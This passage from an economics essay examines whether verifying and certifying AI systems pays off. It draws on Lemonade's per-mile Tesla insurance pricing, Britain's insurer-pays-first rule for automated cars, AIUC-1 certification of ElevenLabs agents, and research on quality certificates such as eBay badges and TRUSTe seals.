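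Even accurate data might not show that the software halves the risk. If owners mostly switch FSD on for easy journeys, those miles would have fewer crashes anyway. Lemonade could still make money, since it covers the journeys people actually take.

The saving on the whole bill is also less than 50%, because Lemonade charges a base rate as well as a price per mile. Suppose, with invented figures, that the base rate is $60 a month and each manual mile costs six cents. An owner who drives 1,000 miles a month would pay $120 without FSD and $90 if it were on for every mile, a saving of 25%. An FSD subscription costs $99 a month, according to InsideEVs, so at these rates the owner would have to drive 3,300 miles a month for the insurance saving to pay for it.

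Lemonade seems to price versions of the system differently. In October it extended the offer to older Teslas that run a lighter version of FSD, with a 30% discount, according to a summary on the investment site Kavout. The argument for a verification advantage predicts this kind of price difference, although the evidence for it still comes largely from the seller.

The claims results would be a better test, but the figures Lemonade's executives presented in November are inconclusive. According to Benzinga's *Lemonade Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), they said that Tesla owners were about 2.2 times as likely to buy a policy as potential car insurance customers in general, but an overly generous discount would also attract buyers. Claims and related costs came to 65% of premiums, but that figure covers all of Lemonade's business, including pet and home insurance.

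### Britain's rule that the insurer pays first

If a car was driving itself when it hit a pedestrian, the person in the driver's seat may have done nothing wrong. The pedestrian might then have to sue the manufacturer and prove that its software was defective. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 instead requires the insurer to compensate people injured when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

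Suppose the pedestrian's injuries come to £200,000. The insurer pays, then examines the car's data. If it can prove that a software fault caused the crash, it can claim the £200,000 from the manufacturer. If it can't, it bears the loss. The pedestrian still has to show that the car caused the accident, and receives less if they were partly to blame, but doesn't have to understand the software.

The insurer is better placed to fight that second case because it has experts and sees many crashes. It also has a strong interest in verification, because it may recover its money only if the manufacturer's records are complete and it can obtain them. Owners who alter the software without permission, or fail to install an update they know is critical to safety, can lose their own cover. The insurer still pays other victims, and may recover that money from the owner.

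The rule doesn't apply to systems that a driver has to supervise, such as FSD, and courts have had little chance to test it. The rule also moves accumulation risk to the manufacturer without removing it. If one update caused crashes in cars covered by 20 insurers, all 20 could pursue the same manufacturer.

### What carries over to AI agents

A mile is a good unit of exposure because anyone can count it and one mile on a given road is much like the next. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 while the rate per mile fell. An insurer that charged by the mile would have collected more as the fleet drove further. For a bank's voice agent, the unit could be a conversation. A general-purpose agent has no obvious equivalent because its tasks vary so much.

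Insurers also know how often people crash, but few companies know how often their staff give customers wrong answers. A bank could find out by having reviewers score a sample of calls without knowing whether a person or the agent handled each one. This would be worth doing before the agent replaces the staff, because afterwards there may be no staff left to compare it with.

A car crash usually harms only the people and property nearby, but an agent with access to a bank's systems can send the same wrong letter to every customer within minutes. The bank can partly make up for the agent's lack of physical limits by capping how many letters or payments it can send in an hour. Without a cap, taking a day to stop the agent might be too slow, whereas stopping Waymo's fleet within a day could prevent most of the harm.

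Compulsory insurance is harder to copy. The British rule works because the law already requires every car to be insured. A legislature could make an AI agent's insurer pay victims first, but this would not help someone harmed by an uninsured agent unless the law also required insurance or set up a fund. Britain has such a fund for victims of uninsured drivers.

Driverless cars do not have a single licensing authority either, even in California. The DMV decides where Waymo may drive, but a federal agency oversees recalls, and the company also needed approval from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). AI agents could also have several supervisors, as long as one of them had the power to restrict a particular activity. A banking regulator could, for example, bar an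 agent from making transfers while letting it answer questions about opening hours. The regulator would need reports of near misses to know when to impose such a restriction. Waymo's cars would have stayed on the freeway if the decision to remove them had waited for insurance claims.

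## Whether being verifiable pays

Tesla owners get Lemonade's discount for automated miles, but Tesla gains only if the discount leads more people to pay for its software. The last two premises of the argument are that verified differences between systems bring cheaper cover, better terms or new customers, and that the gain exceeds the cost of verification.

A seller could gain from being verifiable in three ways. Its insurer might charge less or offer a higher limit for the same premium. Its customers might pay more or buy more. Buyers who refuse to deal with unverified suppliers, as some banks and hospitals might, would begin to consider it. This last gain can be the largest for a single firm because it brings in whole contracts, but it exists only where buyers turn unverified suppliers away.

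### A break-even calculation

Suppose a software firm with $50 million in annual sales pays $500,000 a year for AI insurance, and verification would cost it $300,000 a year. If the insurer takes 20% off the premium, the firm saves $100,000 on insurance but is $200,000 worse off overall. The discount would have to be 60% for the insurance savings alone to cover verification.

Extra sales are worth much more than the 20% discount. If verification raises sales by 2%, or $1 million, and the firm keeps 40% of that after the cost of serving customers, it earns another $400,000. One new $1 million contract from a hospital that would otherwise have refused to buy would earn the same amount. Verification would pay for itself with a 1.5% rise in sales, or a 1% rise with the discount.

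Verification has costs besides the auditor's bill. Jack Limebear, a writer at the voice AI company ElevenLabs, says in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* that certification to AIUC's standard typically takes four to eight weeks. If the firm holds back a new product that would bring in $5 million a year at the same margin, each week of waiting costs about $38,500.

The firm may also have to give up some of the agent's autonomy, because AIUC-1 requires companies to send high-risk outputs to a person for review. If the agent performs a million tasks a year and a person must review 2% of them at $5 each, that costs another $100,000. Xu and colleagues include such costs in their rule that automation is worthwhile only when its expected benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk. They warn that making human review the default weakens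 the economic case for automation.

| | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance discount | +$100,000 | +$100,000 |
| Profit on extra sales | +$400,000 | +$400,000 |
| Verification | −$300,000 | −$300,000 |
| Human review | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |
| Four-week delay | −$154,000 | none |
| Total | −$54,000 | +$100,000 |

The firm loses a little in the first year and makes it back in the second. With an eight-week delay, it would not recover its money until the fourth year.

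Insurance savings can be larger when the insurer would otherwise base its price on a pessimistic estimate of the failure rate. The bank in the earlier pricing example cut its premium from $264,000 to $26,400 by supplying 30,000 clean tests instead of 3,000. It would save money overall if the extra tests cost less than about $8.80 each. But if a competing insurer based its prices on the average estimate, the extra tests would cut the premium from about $88,000 to about $9,000, saving the bank only about $79,000.

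### Why value might move to those who can verify

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give a reason to expect such gains to grow. Their model compares two costs for every task in the economy. The cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the computing power and knowledge available, so it falls as AI improves. The cost to verify the result depends on people:

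cost to verify = expert's wage × time until an error would show ÷ expert's experience

Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour and has twice a novice's experience. If an error in a fare quote would show within six minutes, verifying the quote costs $5. If an error in a sales forecast would take 1,000 hours to show, verifying the forecast costs $50,000. Catalini and colleagues count all 1,000 hours, even though the expert doesn't work throughout, because whoever approved the forecast remains responsible for it. An insurer might carry that responsibility more cheaply by pooling many forecasts.

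A company automates a task when doing so costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than the budget for it, which depends on what the task is worth and what a failure would cost the company. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones.

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone, such as code that automatic tests can check | Runaway risk zone, such as investment advice that takes years to prove wrong |
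| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone, such as repairing a leaking pipe | Pure tacit zone, such as judging which scientific question to spend a career on |

The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks in the safe zone. Suppose AI can cheaply do 80 tasks out of 100, and people can afford to check 50 of those. If better models raise the 80 to 95, but the 15 new tasks are too expensive to check, the verifiable share stays at 50% while the runaway risk zone grows from 30 tasks to 45. Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check to widen, because computing power can grow quickly but expertise takes years to build, and companies that automate junior jobs remove the work that teaches it.

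If every company can buy cheap automated work, competition will push the price of that work towards the cost of computing. Customers will then pay for someone who can check the work and compensate them if it is wrong, because that will still be scarce. Catalini and colleagues predict that AI companies will sell an "indemnified outcome" instead of software. They also expect buyers to pay more for work that comes with a trustworthy record of how a system produced it.

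Catalini and colleagues use their model to explain why verification might become more valuable, but they don't estimate how much more buyers would pay or whether the extra would cover the cost of the evidence. The prediction also assumes that buyers can recognise good evidence.

### When skipping verification is cheaper

The same model shows how skipping verification can be more profitable. Suppose a firm's unchecked agents cause $2 million of harm a year, and $500,000 of verification would prevent $1.2 million of it. A firm that pays for all the harm gains $700,000 by verifying. A firm that pays for only 30% of it would save $360,000, which is less than the verification costs. Verification is profitable only if the firm bears at least 42% of the harm. Catalini and colleagues conclude that as this share approaches zero, companies cut their verification budgets to the minimum and fill the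 runaway risk zone with unmonitored agents.

Rivals can learn from a careful firm's tests without paying for them, so each firm spends less on verification than would be best for all of them together. If buyers also can't tell checked work from unchecked work, unchecked work displaces checked work because it is cheaper.

Customers are unlikely to correct this on their own, because they mostly pay to avoid their own losses. Being verifiable therefore pays least for harm to outsiders, where Trout also expects companies to take too little care.

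Catalini and colleagues want governments to impose strict liability and require insurance and audit trails. Companies would then have to pay for more of the harm, which would create demand for verification. Ohio's liability shield would instead create demand by reducing the liability of verified companies.

### What sellers and certifiers choose to reveal

In 1970 George Akerlof showed that adverse selection can ruin a market for used cars when buyers can't tell good cars from bad, because owners of good cars won't sell at the price of an average one. A seller who can prove that a car is good can get more than that price.

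Paul Milgrom and others showed around 1980 that such proof could lead every seller to reveal its quality. Suppose four sellers each offer an AI agent, and the agents are worth $100,000, $80,000, $60,000 and $40,000 a year to a buyer who can't tell them apart. The buyer offers the average, $70,000, for each. The seller of the best agent proves its quality and gets $100,000. The other three agents are worth $60,000 on average, so the second seller does the same, and then the third. The last seller gains nothing from proof, but the buyer can infer that the one agent without it is worth $40,000.

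This fails if proof is expensive. At $25,000 each, verification still pays for the best seller, but the second would gain only $20,000 by proving its quality, so it stays silent and the buyer learns nothing more. It also fails if some sellers don't know how good their own products are, as Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985, because buyers can't tell whether a silent seller has a bad product or doesn't know its quality. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats the failure of sellers to disclose voluntarily as one of the main theoretical puzzles in the field. The second explanation is plausible for AI, because a company without a certificate may have failed the tests or may never have taken them.

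The cost of earning a certificate can also make it informative, an idea Michael Spence developed in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. Suppose a certificate brings in $200,000. A careful firm could pass for $50,000, while a careless one would have to spend $400,000 on repairs first. Only the careful firm will apply. If the test is so easy that both could pass for $50,000, both will apply, and the certificate won't distinguish them.

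Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, found that a monopoly certifier may earn the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimum standard. Suppose the certifier passes all four AI agents. Buyers will pay $70,000 for any certified agent, but they will assume that an uncertified one is the worst and offer $40,000. The certifier can therefore charge each seller up to $30,000 and collect up to $120,000, even though buyers learn nothing about which agents are better.

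Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Competition did not have this effect on the bond-rating agencies before 2008, whose customers could shop around for a good rating. According to *Opacity and honest certification* (2013), a certifier also has to reveal more when it wants sellers to improve, because a seller has no reason to invest in quality that buyers never find out about.

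Simple pass marks are common, and *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) shows that they are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test. *Coarse Grades* compares America's voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that an appliance meets a standard, with a compulsory label that gives its actual energy use. It also notes that Underwriters Laboratories typically keeps exact test results confidential.

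AIUC-1 fits this pattern. Limebear says a company that passes gets a badge for its marketing and a full report on its results, which a buyer or insurer would have to ask for.

### What ElevenLabs has shown so far

ElevenLabs launched an insured voice agent in February 2026, the first with a policy based on AIUC-1 certification. The company says its agents went through 5,835 tests modelled on real AI failures, in 14 risk categories, and that its customers can now insure against mistakes such as an agent giving a caller wrong information.

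A platform's customers can share the cost of meeting the certification requirements. ElevenLabs says that an agent built on its platform already meets up to 75% of them. According to Limebear, the Italian property website Immobiliare.it certified its agent in four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to set up the tests. If a platform spent $300,000 on safeguards that 100 customers used, each customer's share would be $3,000. That could make certification worthwhile for a business whose insurance premium is too small to justify a separate audit.

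Catalini and colleagues see the ElevenLabs policy as a sign that the market they predict is already forming. AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist goes further in the announcement and says ElevenLabs has proved that "this model works at scale". ElevenLabs has shown that an AI company will go through certification and that insurers will then offer cover. But the announcement contains no insurance price, discount or sales figure. ElevenLabs says that business adoption of its agents is accelerating, but gives no evidence that the certificate is the reason. Employees at more than three quarters of America's 500 largest companies were already using its technology.

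AIUC's claims about price are also only promises so far. At its launch, the company told Fortune (2025) that its insurance would cost less for safer systems. A convincing test would compare two quotes from the same insurer for the same agent, one from before certification and one from after. ElevenLabs could measure the effect on sales by showing the badge to a random half of its potential customers.

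Being verifiable may win sales. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors. But like the firms that told the Geneva Association they would pay more for AI cover, these leaders committed no money, and they didn't say a certificate would change their minds.

### Measured effects of older certificates

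Certified sellers often do better than others, but they may have been better sellers to begin with. In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014) addressed this problem with data from eBay's British website. eBay gives a "top rated" badge to sellers with good records, and sellers can gain or lose it abruptly. This produced about 1.6 million cases in which the same seller offered the same item at the same price, sometimes with the badge and sometimes without.

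The badge raised the chance of a sale by 7%, for example from 20% to 21.4%. Elfenbein and colleagues estimate that buyers would pay about 7% more for an item with the badge. If the software firm in the break-even example got even a quarter of that effect on its sales, it would earn an extra $350,000 in profit, enough to pay for verification.

An AI company might gain less from certification than eBay sellers gained from the badge. The median item in the study cost £14, and a shopper buying from a stranger has little other evidence to judge by, whereas a bank choosing a voice agent can run its own trial and negotiate a warranty. eBay also awards the badge itself and has a reason to keep buyers happy, while AI companies pay their certifiers. The badge's effect was 45% greater for sellers with relatively short records than for those with long ones, so AI start-ups may have more to gain from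 certification than OpenAI or Google, though they are also the least able to spend $300,000 on it.

The closest precedent among business certificates is ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value of the firm* examined 111 announcements by companies that had earned certification. Their share prices rose more than the market's movements would predict, by a statistically significant margin. This shows that investors welcomed the news, but not that customers bought more or that the companies became harder to hack.

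Investors may react to a certificate partly because they can see it. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) describes it as a "badge" that a company can display, unlike other security investments that may be more effective. A company that wants to impress buyers could therefore spend money on the certificate instead of on security measures that would do more good.

Evidence on sales is broader but harder to interpret. A World Bank review, *The effects of adopting international standards*, found 12 studies of how standards affect sales growth, all of which reported a positive effect. But well-run companies may be more likely both to seek certificates and to grow. Other studies of certified companies have found no significant difference in sales.

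### The seal on untrustworthy websites

A certificate can be worth buying even if customers learn nothing useful from it. In the 2000s many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year for it. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked about half a million popular websites against data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on separate virtual computers to look for spyware.

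Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and whether they were commercial, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or asked for email addresses.

Edelman blames adverse selection. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves, and a dishonest site has more to gain from looking honest. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Judging sites by their later behaviour, Edelman found that none of TRUSTe's first 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members were eight years later.

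TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both sides could be right, because TRUSTe checked what sites disclosed about their use of personal information, and its rules did not forbid sending hundreds of emails a week or distributing spyware. Visitors who saw the seal probably took it as a sign of general good conduct. A buyer could make the same mistake with an AI certificate, for instance by assuming that an agent that passed tests for leaking data also gives accurate advice.

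Edelman suggests that some visitors were slow to learn to ignore the seal, or never did, even though it was a poor guide. A site could test whether the seal brought in more registrations by showing it to only some visitors, and hundreds of sites kept renewing. The seal may well have earned sites more than it cost, which is all that the fifth premise requires of a certificate.

BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, evaluated its applicants in detail but did worse commercially. Only 3 of the 287 sites with its seal in Edelman's sample were untrustworthy, though these numbers are too small to be confident that its members were better than average. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applications. It then closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. If customers can't tell a strict certificate from a lenient one, they give sellers no reason to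 choose the strict one.

### Competition from better products

Buyers may also care more about what a system can do than about who has checked it. Suppose a bank is choosing between a certified voice agent that resolves 75% of calls and an uncertified one that resolves 80%. With 2 million calls a year, the uncertified agent resolves 100,000 more. If each of those calls would otherwise cost $4 in staff time, the uncertified agent saves an extra $400,000 a year. That is more than the highest premium in the earlier pricing example, so even free insurance would not make the certified agent cheaper.

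Catalini and colleagues reply that this kind of lead won't last. New abilities spread quickly through open models and widely available services, so most companies can rent similar reasoning ability and will have to compete on trust. This argument is convincing when products perform about equally well, but less so while new models are still noticeably better than old ones. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, an agent that waits eight weeks for certification will launch able to handle tasks only about 73% as long as the newest agents can.

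Capability matters less to a buyer that cannot accept certain failures. A hospital may refuse an unverified system however many hours it would save, because the hospital could lose its licence over one serious error. Sellers need certification to sell to such buyers at all, so they don't have to weigh it against a few percentage points of performance.

### Once competitors are certified too

An early certificate can win customers from rivals, but the rivals can get certified too. On eBay, the badge's effect was about 50% greater in categories where few listings had it than in those where many did. Elfenbein and colleagues also found that as more sellers earned the badge, other sellers in the same category lost sales, especially those who already had it.

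Suppose the software firm's extra 2% of sales comes entirely from competitors. Once those competitors are also certified, the firm's sales fall back to their original level, but it still pays $300,000 a year for verification. If it gives up the certificate, it may lose customers to certified rivals, so it keeps paying. All the firms then have higher costs and none has an advantage. Their customers may still be better off if the tests have made the products safer.

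Limebear compares AIUC-1 to the security standards for card payments and cloud services, which spare buyers from vetting every supplier themselves. If AIUC-1 becomes as common, it will save buyers effort without setting any seller apart. All certified sellers could still gain if hesitant businesses started using AI because of the standard, since sellers would not have to take the extra sales from one another.

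A pass mark also encourages sellers to do just enough to pass. Hui, Jin and Liu, in *Designing Quality Certificates*, studied what happened when eBay based its certificate less on buyers' reports and more on its own administrative data. Sellers could then target the threshold more precisely, and sales seemed to become more concentrated among large sellers. If the same happened with AI certificates, accumulation risk would grow.

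A careful company can keep an advantage if buyers and insurers look beyond certification. Two certified agents may have failure rates of 0.01% and 0.1%, and an insurer that sees the full test results can charge less to cover the first for as long as the difference lasts. The company may also have years of records showing which outputs its experts rejected and why. Catalini and colleagues argue that such records make verification cheaper and are hard for rivals to copy, because few companies publish their mistakes.
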